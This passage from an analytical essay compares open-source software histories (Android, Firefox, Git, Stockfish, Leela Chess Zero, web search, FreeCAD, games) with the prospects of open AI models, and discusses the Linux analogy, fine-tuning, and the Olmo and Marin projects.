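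That figure became public because Oracle, which had acquired Java when it bought Sun, sued Google in 2010 over the copied lines. In January 2016 Oracle's lawyer told the court that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit, the International Business Times reported. Google objected that the numbers were based on confidential documents. Oracle had calculated them itself, and Business Insider's *Why the new 'leaked' Android numbers put Google in such an uncomfortable* position found it unclear how. Fortune (2016) reported that an expert hired by Oracle reached a larger total, with $29 billion from advertising and search and $11.6 billion from apps and phones. Oracle was seeking damages, so it had a reason to prefer high figures. It lost in 2021, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use.

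Even accurate revenue figures would overstate what Google gained by owning Android, because without it many of the same people would have used Google on other phones. If the $29 billion had come through iPhones on the 34% terms, Google would have paid Apple about $9.9 billion of it. Owning Android would have saved Google less than that, because Google also shared advertising revenue with some Android phone makers and mobile networks.

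But a rival might also have replaced Google altogether. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) compared Android devices that had Google's search app pre-installed with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. In 2016, people made more than 95% of their searches through Google on the Android devices, but under 25% on the Windows phones. Windows phone buyers may have preferred Microsoft's products, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 percentage points.

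### Keeping control of code that anyone may copy

Google wrote most of Android's code and decided what went into it, although the main licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use and change the code without paying or publishing their changes. Apache 2.0 is more permissive than the Linux kernel's licence. According to Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project, the public version of Android, Google worked on the next version internally while everyone else used the current one. Companies that licensed Google's apps could see the unfinished version.

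Those apps gave Google more control than the code did. The open code covers the basic features of a phone, but the Play Store, Google Search and many other apps and services are proprietary. The Commission found that the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android outside China. Phone buyers expected to have it and couldn't lawfully download it themselves.

To include the Play Store, a phone maker had to pre-install Google's search app and its Chrome browser. It also had to agree not to sell any device running a fork of Android that Google hadn't approved. A company that sold 20 million Android phones a year, for example, would have risked losing the Play Store on all of them if it had tried selling 100,000 phones with Fire OS, Amazon's fork. The Commission found evidence that such terms had kept several large manufacturers from developing and selling Fire OS devices.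 Amazon didn't have this problem when it forked Elasticsearch, because it needed nothing else from Elastic.

Huawei's experience suggests how much Google's apps help sell Android phones. In 2019 US sanctions stopped Google from supplying them for new Huawei phones, though Huawei could still use the open code. Its phones continued to sell well in China, where phones don't come with Google's apps anyway, but its sales elsewhere fell sharply. Later sanctions also cut off its supply of advanced chips, so losing the apps explains only part of the decline.

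### The European case

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for bundling Search and Chrome with the Play Store, banning unapproved forks, and paying large manufacturers and networks not to install any rival search app. The Commission did not object to Android's open-source model.

A phone maker lost Google's entire payment if it put a rival search engine on any of its phones. For example, if Google paid a maker $50 million a year to keep rivals off its 10 million phones, a rival that wanted to be on one million of them would have had to make up the whole $50 million, or $50 a phone. The Commission found that no rival could have paid such compensation and still made a profit.

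Google argued that it needed the bundling to earn back its investment. The Commission answered that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year, and that Google would have earned a lot from search advertising without the restrictions. Google defended the ban on forks as a way to prevent fragmentation, in which apps written for one version of Android fail on another. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical standards for the phones that carried its apps without restricting other phones. This objection is strong because the ban covered devices on which Google's apps would never run.

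In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about the payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google said it was disappointed and that "Android has created more choice for everyone, not less", as BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn* (2022) reported. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. According to its *Google Android* (2026), the agreements on forks were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android, and the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the agreements.

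That leaves open how well a fork would have done. Google changed its European contracts in October 2018 so that phone makers could sell phones with unapproved versions of Android, and no fork has won a large share of the market there since. The change may have come too late, after users and app developers had settled on Google's version. It's also possible that few phone makers wanted a fork enough to pay for its development.

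### Less public development, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025 Google developed some parts of Android in public, including its Bluetooth software and the tools that build the system. It kept a public and a private copy of the code, and these often conflicted. For example, if a public change added an accessibility option to the end of a list that had a different length in the private copy, an engineer might have to reconcile the two by hand. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) reported that Google decided in March 2025 to move all development to the private copy and keep publishing the code of finished releases.

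Google's reason was plausible, and the change was smaller than it sounded because most of the work was already private. But Google could have removed the conflicts by making all development public instead. Outsiders without a licence for Google's apps now have to propose changes to code that is weeks or months old.

Google then began taking longer to publish Android's code. It used to release the code within days of most updates to its own Pixel phones, but the code for the September 2025 update took two months, according to heise online's *Android*. In January 2026 Google cut source releases from four a year to two, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). Google said this would simplify development and promised to continue monthly security patches.

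GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android focused on privacy and security, disputed how well Google kept that promise. *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026) describes the project's complaints about the September 2026 update. Pixel phones received security fixes to code that all Android phones share, but Google hadn't included them in the patches for other manufacturers. The update also gave app developers new functions that were missing from the public code. GrapheneOS had already adapted its software to the update but had no permission to release the adapted version. It also waited more than two weeks for code that the GNU project's licence obliges Google to supply.

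Google published the missing code in early December, its first full release since June. Keverenge (2026) expects the next one with Android 18 in the second quarter of 2027 (*Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*). Android's open version can therefore now trail its closed version by several months, and Google sets the lag by choosing when to publish.

Google is also tightening its control over apps. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, even those they distribute outside the Play Store. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that the rule will begin to spread worldwide in January 2027, and that Google says registered apps already make up over 99% of installations.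 *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that students and hobbyists can skip the fee and identity check if they share an app with no more than 50 devices.

Google says it wants to stop scammers from pressuring people into installing malicious apps. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that users can still allow unregistered apps by changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours, and that people who install apps from a computer with a developers' tool don't have to wait. The Keep Android Open campaign, whose supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the open-source app store F-Droid, therefore overstates the rule when it warns that there will be "no opt-out", though few ordinary users are likely to use either method. The rule applies only to phones that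 Google has certified, so the freedom to copy Android's code gives no protection against it.

### A company's choice

Android still reached most of the world's smartphone users. Google was activating 400,000 devices a day in 2011, and by 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android. Measured by web traffic, its share was slightly above 70% in 2025. Some features in its early versions were also ahead of Apple's, so an open product can reach the frontier and help advance it if a rich company pays for the work.

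This part of Android's history is the most relevant to AI, because Meta and Nvidia have also released open models while earning most of their money from other products. Google began work on Android before the iPhone existed, and it wanted to protect search whether or not it had a leader to follow. A company with a similarly strong interest might therefore keep developing open models even if the closed laboratories slowed down. It might equally stop, or publish its work later and under stricter terms, once that suited it better.

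Android provides much less evidence about what a community could do. Independent projects such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS mostly adapt each version after Google publishes it. The licence would let them continue from the latest public code without Google, as open developers did with ZFS after Oracle stopped publishing its changes. But after Google made development private and halved the number of source releases, GrapheneOS still built its next version on the code that Google published in December.

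## When leaders stalled, when volunteers pooled computers, and when open projects never caught up

In most of the cases so far, the proprietary leader kept improving its product, and a single programmer, a university group or one company could afford the early work. AI may differ on both points, because the closed laboratories could slow down and open developers would still need a lot of money to continue. The next cases vary in both respects.

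### Firefox and Internet Explorer 6

Microsoft worked quickly on its browser while Netscape was ahead. Slivka (2021), in *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired*, recalls that the team he led released three versions in 22 months, with many members working 80 to 100 hours a week. According to the release dates in Coding Horror's *Did IE6 Make Web 2.0 Possible?*, Microsoft released each version within 18 months of the previous one, up to Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001. It then took more than five years to release the next version.

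After Microsoft beat Netscape, hardly anybody was adding features to its browser, which nearly everyone used. In an article quoted by Willison (2004), an unnamed Microsoft executive said the company had "effectively disbanded" the browser group after its win. *Arc browser is a revelation on the Mac* says Microsoft moved the team to platform work, and rejects the popular explanation that the company had become lazy.

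Netscape published its source code in 1998, and an open project called Mozilla continued the work. In 2002, according to Emerge Agency's *How Microsoft lost the Browser Wars*, some of Mozilla's developers cut its bulky package down to a simple browser, which they later named Firefox. Version 1.0 came out in November 2004. Coding Horror found that Internet Explorer 6 reached its highest share, around 95%, in the middle of that year. So until a good alternative was ready, Microsoft lost almost no market share by failing to improve its browser. Internet Explorer's share fell to about 85% by late 2006 (Creative Bloq's *Dean Hachamovitch*), and Firefox had a third of the market by 2009, according to The Irish Times (2022).

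Firefox mostly supplied features that the leading browser lacked. People liked its tabs and pop-up blocking, but Opera, a small proprietary browser, already had both. Firefox did advance the frontier with extensions, small additions that any programmer could write. One extension, Firebug, let web developers inspect and change a page while it was running, and other browsers later built in similar tools.

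AOL, which had bought Netscape, employed much of the team until 2003 and then gave the new Mozilla Foundation $2 million. Search companies then provided most of the money. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes how Google shares advertising revenue with browser makers that send it searches. Google is Firefox's default search engine, as Yahoo was from 2014 to 2017. Firefox, like Android, was a complement of search.

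The stall ended because of Firefox. The executive whom Willison quoted said Microsoft had rebuilt its browser team after noticing Firefox's gains, and Internet Explorer 7 came out six days before Firefox 2.0. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, hurt Firefox more and passed it about three years later. Most of Chrome's code is open too, so open code stayed at the frontier, but one rich company was paying for it. AI laboratories that had slowed down voluntarily might likewise speed up once an open rival came close, unless an agreement prevented them.

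### Git and BitKeeper

In 2002 Linus Torvalds began managing the Linux source code with BitKeeper, a proprietary program for tracking changes. Its author, Larry McVoy, had designed it partly with Torvalds in mind (Willis, 2016), and kernel developers could use it for free. The usual open tools kept a project's history on one central server. BitKeeper gave every developer a full copy and merged their work later, which suited a project with thousands of contributors. Linux Journal's *A Git Origin Story* says that after three years of intense effort, no open alternative had come closer to meeting Torvalds's needs.

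In early 2005 the programmer Andrew Tridgell started working out how BitKeeper communicated over a network so he could write a free program that did the same. McVoy withdrew the free licence and gave the kernel developers three months to move to something else (*BitKeeper and Linux*). Torvalds announced the break on 6 April, and by 13 April he had written version 0.04 of Git, which he called "a stupid (but extremely fast) directory content manager" (*Torvalds codes temporary replacement for Bitkeeper*, 2005). In June he used Git to release a new kernel.

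Git computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file and each snapshot of the project. If two folders have the same hash, their contents are the same, so Git doesn't need to look inside them. This makes it fast on projects with many thousands of files. The idea of giving everyone a full copy was older than BitKeeper, and Monotone, another open tool, already used hashes in this way. So Git began as a replacement for BitKeeper, and its main advance was speed. Torvalds wrote it while working for Open Source Development Labs (*Bitmover ends free Bitkeeper, replacement sought for managing Linux kernel code* (2005)), which a group of technology companies funded. Git later became the standard. McVoy's company made BitKeeper open source in 2016, and Microsoft moved the Windows source code to Git in 2017.

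Three years of work produced no good enough replacement for BitKeeper, and then Torvalds wrote Git in a few weeks. He knew best what the kernel needed, but he probably had no reason to write a replacement while he could use BitKeeper for free. Easy access to a closed product can delay an open one. Perhaps open AI developers who now rely on distillation would also do more original work if they lost access to closed models. But training a frontier model takes far more than a few weeks of one excellent programmer's time.

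### Ten billion games of chess

Stockfish is a free chess program that began in 2008 as a fork of an earlier one, Glaurung. The proprietary program Rybka led the rating lists at the time. These lists use the Elo scale, on which the difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the stronger one's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

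A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%. But most changes to a strong program are worth only a point or two, and a programmer can't tell by looking whether they help. Until 2013 one maintainer, Marco Costalba, did the testing, which a contributor to the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* called "a real bottleneck". Gary Linscott then wrote Fishtest, which spreads the work among volunteers' computers:

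1. A developer submits a change.
2. The volunteers' machines download the current program and the changed one, and compile both, as Fishtest's documentation explains.
3. The two versions play each other, first in very fast games and then, if the change looks good, in slower ones.
4. The server adds up the results and accepts or rejects the change.

Testing a change takes so many games because the effects are tiny. A change worth 2 Elo points gives an expected score of 50.29%. If 60% of games are draws, the typical random error after 1,000 games is one percentage point, which is large enough to hide the effect. Reducing the error to half the size of the effect takes about 48,000 games. In 2013 a change had to pass tests of 16,000 fast games and 60,000 slower ones. Fishtest now compares two hypotheses, that the change helps and that it does nothing, and stops a test early once the results are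 about 19 times as probable under either one as under the other.

Fishtest started with at most six computers at a time. The Chessprogramming wiki counted 1,130 testers by June 2018, and by November 2026 the volunteers had played more than 10.3 billion games. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first twelve months and reached the top of the main rating lists. Its record in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs, shows how the lead changed hands:

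| Date | Stockfish against proprietary programs |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Lost to Houdini, 23–25 |
| May 2014 | Beat Komodo, 35.5–28.5 |
| 2015 | Lost to Komodo, 46.5–53.5 |
| 2018 | Beat Houdini, 59–41, and Komodo, 60–40 |

In one 2025 rating list, Stockfish 17.1 had 3,854 points and the proprietary Torch had 3,801, a gap that predicts a score of about 58% for Stockfish against Torch. Stockfish 18 and 19, both released in 2026, each gained up to about 45 points in tests against the previous version.

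Here volunteers set the pace while proprietary rivals kept improving, which makes this the best case in software for optimists about open AI models. It was also cheap, since the roughly 20,900 years of processor time the volunteers have donated would cost about $5.5 million at 3 cents an hour. The work is also unusually easy to divide because each game is independent, and the final score shows whether a change helped without anyone's judgment.

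### Rebuilding AlphaZero

In December 2017 Google's DeepMind lab described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The network trains on games the program plays against itself, and the improved network then plays the next games. AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level after four hours of training, then beat it in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's own chips to generate the training games. DeepMind published the method but did not release the program.

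Linscott announced an open version, Leela Chess Zero, on 9 January 2018. Volunteers downloaded the latest network, ran it against itself on their graphics processors and sent the games to a central server, which did the training. Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, put the program at about 2,700 points on good hardware that April, around the level of a top human grandmaster. It was still weak by computer standards, and in its first championship it won only one of 28 games, and that was because its opponent crashed. In early 2019 it lost the final to Stockfish 49.5–50.5, and in May it won the next final 53.5–46.5.

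Leela had probably passed AlphaZero within about a year and a half of the first AlphaZero paper. Nobody outside DeepMind could play the two against each other, but the version of Stockfish that Leela beat was much newer than the one AlphaZero had beaten. By then, Leela's developers had strengthened the program using details that were missing from the first paper and that DeepMind published in December 2018.

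DeepMind then moved on to other problems, and the volunteers continued. In 2022 they replaced AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer, the design behind language models, and their networks are now larger and more efficient than the original. This is the closest precedent for open developers carrying AI forward after the leader has stopped. But the task was much smaller than training a large language model. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on about 44 million games of chess, and by 2025 Leela's volunteers were playing about a million a day, enough to match that in about six weeks. The volunteers also only had to divide up the game-playing, while machines that train a large language model together have to exchange data constantly.

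Stockfish has been ahead of Leela since 2020, partly because its developers have used Leela's evaluations to train it. In the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), a contributor who posts as jorose expected both teams to agree that Stockfish is now the stronger. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a kind that a Japanese programmer, Yu Nasu, had invented for shogi. They trained the networks in version 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19 they rescored all the training positions with a strong Leela network. This is distillation from one open project to another, so open developers don't always need a closed model to learn from, provided that somebody can afford to train an open one that is good enough.

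### Web search

Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, whose search engine Nutch led to Hadoop, thought in 2004 that running a search engine was affordable. They estimated that a billion-page index handling 50 searches a second would cost about $30,000 a month. They also expected improvements in search quality to slow down, which would let open developers catch up. But they didn't plan to run a public service themselves, and Nutch's FAQ left that to "commercial ventures that can afford it".

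Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, did try with Wikia Search, which his company closed on 31 March 2009. Wales (2009) wrote in *Update on Wikia* that he would have funded it indefinitely "in a different economy". MediaPost's *Wikia Search Shuts Down* (2009) reported him saying that the project needed at least another year or two before the public could use it. It also reported that the closure eliminated two full-time jobs, which gives an idea of how small the attempt was.

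Capital is an obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. The US District Court cited Google's 2020 estimate that Apple would have to spend around $20 billion to reproduce the equipment behind Google's search. Running the search engine cost Google $8.4 billion that year. But Microsoft has plenty of money, and its search engine, Bing, handled only about 6% of American searches.

Proprietary data explains much of the rest. When people click on a result, or come back at once and try another, Google learns which pages answer which questions. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much of this data as Google gets in 13 months. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google. Newer ranking methods that use language models need less of this data, but the court found that they hadn't removed the need for it.

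A rival also has to reach users, and most people keep the search engine that comes with their device. Neeva, a well-funded start-up, built its own index and ranking system but failed because it couldn't become the default on any major browser. Mehta (2025), the judge in the case, concluded that Google's contracts had kept rivals from gathering the searches they needed to compete.

Programmers search the web all day, so a shortage of programmers among the users can't be the explanation here. Programmers have also written very good open search software where none of these obstacles applies. For example, Elasticsearch, which searches an organisation's own documents, runs on a library that Cutting wrote.

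The latest attempt, the European project OpenWebSearch.eu, announced its results in August 2026. Over 42 months it had collected about 39 billion web addresses with €8.5 million of EU money, roughly a two-thousandth of Google's estimate for Apple. Its members acknowledge that its index is smaller than commercial ones, and for legal reasons only researchers may use it. CERN, one of the partners, points out that it is an index and not a search engine.

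### Engineering design software

Mechanical engineers design parts in programs such as SolidWorks. The main open alternative is FreeCAD, whose oldest files date from January 2001, according to the FreeCAD wiki. More than two decades later, Hackaday's *Dune 3D* (2024) judged that no open program for 3D design matched the commercial ones. A reader commenting on LWN's *A survey of free CAD systems* (2023) found FreeCAD much harder to use than SolidWorks and complained of crashes and poor documentation.

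FreeCAD's best-known fault shows why the work is hard. An engineer might drill a hole in the sixth face of a block, then go back to an earlier step and add a notch. The notch creates new faces, the program renumbers the faces, and the hole may move to a different side. Fixing this means tracking each face through every change, which affects nearly the whole program. FreeCAD's developers largely fixed it in version 1.0, in November 2024.

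All such programs depend on a geometry kernel, the code that calculates what happens when shapes meet. quaoar.su's *Introduction to OpenCascade and CAD modelling kernels* lists only a handful of kernels. Even SolidWorks uses Parasolid, which Siemens owns and licenses to other companies. FreeCAD uses Open CASCADE, a formerly commercial kernel whose owner opened the code around 2000.

Capital matters less here than in search, though a good geometry kernel takes many years of skilled work. Private data probably matters a little, because vendors see the difficult parts in their customers' designs. The strongest explanation seems to be that users are rarely developers, and few mechanical engineers can repair a kernel written in C++.

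But Blender, an open program for 3D animation, has the same disadvantage, since most of its users are artists. It is still good enough that a small Latvian team used it to make the film *Flow*, which won an Oscar in 2025. Blender's foundation pays full-time developers with money from companies and users. Paid developers can evidently make up for users who don't program, and FreeCAD had very few paid developers for most of its history.

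### Big-budget games

*The Last of Us Part II* cost about $220 million to make, according to Sony documents from a 2023 court case. No open project has produced a comparable game. Volunteers have worked on *0 A.D.*, a historical strategy game, since the early 2000s, and it resembles commercial games from around the time work started.

Many programmers play games, so a lack of developers among the users is again a poor explanation. Private data doesn't explain the gap either, because a game needs none about its users. Capital explains most of it. The money goes largely to artists, actors, writers and designers, who must finish nearly everything before anyone can play the game properly. The studio earns the money back by selling copies, which is difficult if everybody may copy the game for free. The work is also hard to divide among strangers, because no automatic test shows whether a scene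 is moving or a level is fun.

Open developers have done much better with game engines, the software that games are built on. Studios sell games that run on Godot, an open engine. An engine is useful long before it is complete, and its users are programmers.

### Fifteen cases side by side

In the table, "low" means less than about $10 million before the first useful version, "medium" means $10–100 million, and "high" means more than $100 million. These are rough estimates.

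| Open project | Leader | Upfront cost | Testing a contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Moving | Low | Easy | Replaced Unix, then advanced beyond it |
| GCC | Moving | Low | Easy | Near parity, later behind Intel on its chips |
| LLVM | Moving | Low | Easy | Parity, and rivals now build on it |
| Postgres | Moving | Low | Moderate | Originated ideas, later caught up in other areas |
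| Hadoop | Moving | Medium | Moderate | Stayed behind Google |
| eBPF | Moving at first | Low | Moderate | Caught up after 13 years, then led |
| Kubernetes | Moving | Medium | Moderate | Began behind Google, then set the pace |
| Android | Moving | High | Hard | Parity, with some features first |
| Firefox | Stalled | Medium, after Netscape's spending | Moderate | Overtook, then lost to Chrome |
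| Git | Withdrew free licence | Low | Easy | Replaced BitKeeper and became the standard |
| Stockfish | Moving | Low | Very easy | Overtook and still leads |
| Leela Chess Zero | Stopped | Low | Very easy | Probably passed AlphaZero in 18 months |
| Web search | Moving | High | Hard without users | Never caught up |
| FreeCAD | Moving | Medium | Hard | Still behind |
| Big-budget games | Moving | High | Hard | Never caught up |

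All three open projects whose leader stalled caught up, but this is weak evidence that a stalled leader helps, because 11 of the 15 projects caught up or came close at some point. Three projects picked at random from the table would all have done so 36% of the time. The effect of cost is no more certain. Two of the three expensive projects failed, and chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 15% of the time.

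Even these figures are generous, because they are calculated as if mostly famous cases were a fair sample. Somebody else might also label several rows differently. The cheap projects tend to be easy to test, so the table can't separate the effect of low cost from the effect of easy testing. It also has no case in which the leader stopped and the next step cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is what open AI developers would face.

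## The Linux argument for open AI models and its critics, 2023 to 2026

Meta gave researchers its first Llama language model in February 2023, and in July it released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter alongside Llama 3.1 that compared open models with Linux. His argument has four steps:

1. The big computer companies each spent heavily on their own closed versions of Unix, and it was hard to imagine anyone else producing software that advanced.
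2. Linux became popular at first because it cost less and developers could change it however they liked.
3. So many people and companies then built on Linux that it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix.
4. AI will develop in a similar way.

The software record supports the first two steps. Linux spread among supercomputer owners largely because it was free and they could modify it, although FreeBSD had the same advantages and lost to Linux. The third step is also broadly right, since read-copy update and eBPF took Linux beyond proprietary Unix, but company engineers did most of that work. The former Red Hat employee peteridah notes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to license an operating system, made more money from Linux than the companies selling it.

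The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Hadoop and FreeCAD were also free and easy to modify, and neither overtook the products it followed. Linux improved because people who changed it for their own purposes could send their changes back, and the next version included them. Zuckerberg's argument holds only if something similar happens with models.

He also expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. They weren't, and Meta has since changed its policy on openness more than once, but that is mainly evidence about Meta rather than about open models in general.

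### Kernel patches and fine-tunes

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) published the most detailed reply, *Open-Access AI*, that October. They didn't deny that open models could catch up, and they called Zuckerberg's forecast "bold but plausible" given how much Meta was spending. But they objected that outsiders could do far less to improve a model like Llama than programmers had done for Linux.

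Outsiders can't rebuild a model from its weights as they can rebuild Linux from its source code. Anyone with the kernel's source can change how it shares out processor time and compile a complete new kernel on an ordinary PC within an hour or so. Training produces a model's weights but discards most of the detail in the training data. Nobel and colleagues compare recovering the data from the weights to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake. Apple could build Darwin, the base of macOS, from the source code of BSD and GNU, but even a brilliant engineer could not have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2 alone.

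That example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since Llama 2's data wouldn't have been enough either. Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text. Other companies have also built strong models without seeing Meta's data. Missing data makes a successor more expensive to build, which matters much more to a university than to a company like DeepSeek.

The second difference is how people contribute. Intel and AMD write the kernel code that supports their own chips and send it to the Linux project. Suppose an Intel engineer changes 30 lines to save power on a new processor. A maintainer can read the lines, check that they run only on that processor, test them and merge them. Someone else's file system fix can go in the same day, usually without conflict.

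Now suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case the hospital's discharge letters. Each training step works roughly like this:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the hospital's letters

The gradient shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, so each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. After thousands of steps, billions of weights may have changed a little, and no reviewer can read those changes the way a maintainer reads 30 lines of code. The formula also covers only the letters, so it doesn't protect the model's ability to write Python or speak Thai. The original developer could protect these abilities by mixing in some of the original training data, which the hospital doesn't have. Engineers can limit the damage by training only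 a small set of added weights or by mixing in public data, but they still have to test the model to find out what else changed.

DeepSeek's work on one of Alibaba's models shows how large both the gains and the losses can be. DeepSeek took the weights of Qwen 2.5 32B and trained them on the outputs of its own model R1. Ai2 later tested the result alongside the version that Alibaba had trained for general use:

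| Test | Alibaba's version | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

DeepSeek, an outsider with access only to Qwen's weights, therefore greatly improved the model's mathematics, which is hard to dismiss as the "tinkering" that Nobel and colleagues describe. But the result was much worse at chat, so Alibaba could hardly have merged it into Qwen like a patch. Part of the loss may have come from starting with Alibaba's base model, which lacked Alibaba's chat training. DeepSeek also had a far stronger model of its own to use as a teacher, which few outsiders have.

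Finally, Nobel and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model isn't a true fork. Programmers who fork the Linux kernel can take it in any direction and keep importing improvements from the original. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps the structure and limitations of the model it came from. When the developer trains a new model from scratch, a hospital that fine-tuned the old one can't carry its changed weights over, because the weights in the two models don't correspond, so it has to fine-tune again. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same model sometimes combines their skills, but nobody can reliably predict when that will work.

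The hospital can reuse its letters, though, and could send them to the developer to train the next model if privacy law allowed. The closest thing in AI to a kernel patch is therefore a piece of training data or training code. Outsiders can contribute these properly only if they can see the existing data and code.

### The recipe and the installed version

In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert draws his own version of the Linux comparison. He compares the full training recipe, meaning the data, code and settings, to the operating system, and says released weights are closer to one installed version. An installed version goes out of date but can stay useful for years, and many companies still run systems built on Llama 3. People can modify the recipe and run it again to produce new weights. In the best cases, Lambert writes, the community can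 also contribute better data or training code to the next model.

Others had made similar distinctions. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, separates the code that runs a model from the code that built it, and calls a model without the build code "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), judges models by the four freedoms of free software: to use, study, modify and share it. It argues that people who have only the weights can study and modify a model only within limits.

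Lambert's comparison answers much of the objection about contributions, at least for fully open models. A reviewer can read a change to the training code and try it on a small model before anybody pays for a large one. Before its largest run, Marin, a fully open project that began at Stanford, trained four smaller versions using about 1% of the computing the final run would need, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The team noticed unusually large gradients and added a correction to keep the large run from going wrong.

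Ai2 found that small models can do no better than chance on some tasks, and that differences between two versions are often too small to distinguish from noise. Its developers had to group similar tasks, design substitute measures for small models and drop some noisy tests. Stockfish's volunteers face the same statistical problem, but they can resolve it by playing another 50,000 games. A training recipe that helps at one billion parameters may also stop helping at a hundred billion.

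The comparison with an operating system is weakest on the cost of building and testing a new version. A Linux contributor can compile the kernel and check the whole product at home for almost nothing, which an Olmo contributor can't do with a model. Training and testing Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on as many as 1,024 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding all the experiments that produced the training recipe.

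Lambert doesn't expect the recipe to spread by itself as Linux did. He thinks open-source AI will depend increasingly on Nvidia, which reportedly plans to spend $26 billion on open models because companies that train or run their own models buy its chips. Nvidia releases all the training data it legally can. If neither Nvidia nor anyone else profits from open models, Lambert thinks they will most likely specialise in cheap, narrow jobs while closed models still do the most valuable work. He also notes that fewer developers now release base models, the versions from before reasoning training, which outsiders need to do that training differently.

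### How far the fully open models have come

Ai2's Olmo is the best test of Lambert's comparison, because outsiders have had access to its recipe since February 2024. Ai2's report on Olmo 3 compares the improved Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. Olmo scored higher on seven of the sixteen tests and lower on nine. It was much better at following precise instructions (68.1 against 37.3) and clearly worse on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3). Ai2 chose the tests, but it trained Olmo on only a sixth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen.

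This was close to parity with a model that Alibaba had released about eight months earlier, and only among models of that size. The Qwen 3 family already included a larger model, with 235 billion parameters. Lambert's October 2026 list of key fully open models still ended with Olmo 3, from November 2025, but his list of key open-weight models had gained four entries in 2026.

A more recent estimate comes from Marin, a project that now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. On 29 October 2026 it released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that uses about 2 billion of them at a time. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer works on the project, so he had little reason to exaggerate the gap. Snowball must be further behind the best closed models, since these are also ahead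 of the best open-weight models, most of which are far larger than Snowball.

Computing power is only part of the reason. After pretraining, post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Feuer says there is very little good public data for the reinforcement-learning part of post-training, and that other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers. Marin had to build its own data and tools in the open. It has still progressed quickly. Snowball's base version beat the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the tests used at that model's launch, with a tenth of the computing power.

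The evidence on outside contributions is less encouraging. The Olmo 3 report names 67 authors. Of these, 59 had an Ai2 affiliation, including all 30 core contributors, and the other eight worked at universities. An author list leaves out people who supplied a public dataset or fixed a bug, so it can't be compared directly with the thousands of names in the Linux kernel's records. But the Olmo 3 team looks much more like the Berkeley group of the 1980s than like Linux. Marin has also relied on employees, although it works in public on GitHub, where anyone can read its plans and results. Its full-time staff grew from one to ten in just over a year, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*.

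Outsiders have mostly used Olmo for research. Ai2 lists independent work that uncovered unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of text by human authors. The Open Source Initiative describes another study, in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. Nobody could do this with weights alone. This research is valuable, but it improves the next Olmo only indirectly.

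### Building around the model

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has followed open source since the 1990s, thinks the debate pays too much attention to weights, which he calls "just table stakes". He argues that what mattered in software was an "architecture of participation", a small core with standard connections that let people add to it without asking permission. His main example is the Apache web server. Netscape and Microsoft packed their servers with features in the 1990s, while Apache stayed simple, let anyone write extensions, and soon became the most popular server by far. OpenOffice, a free office suite built as one large block, never attracted much of a community, although its code was open too.

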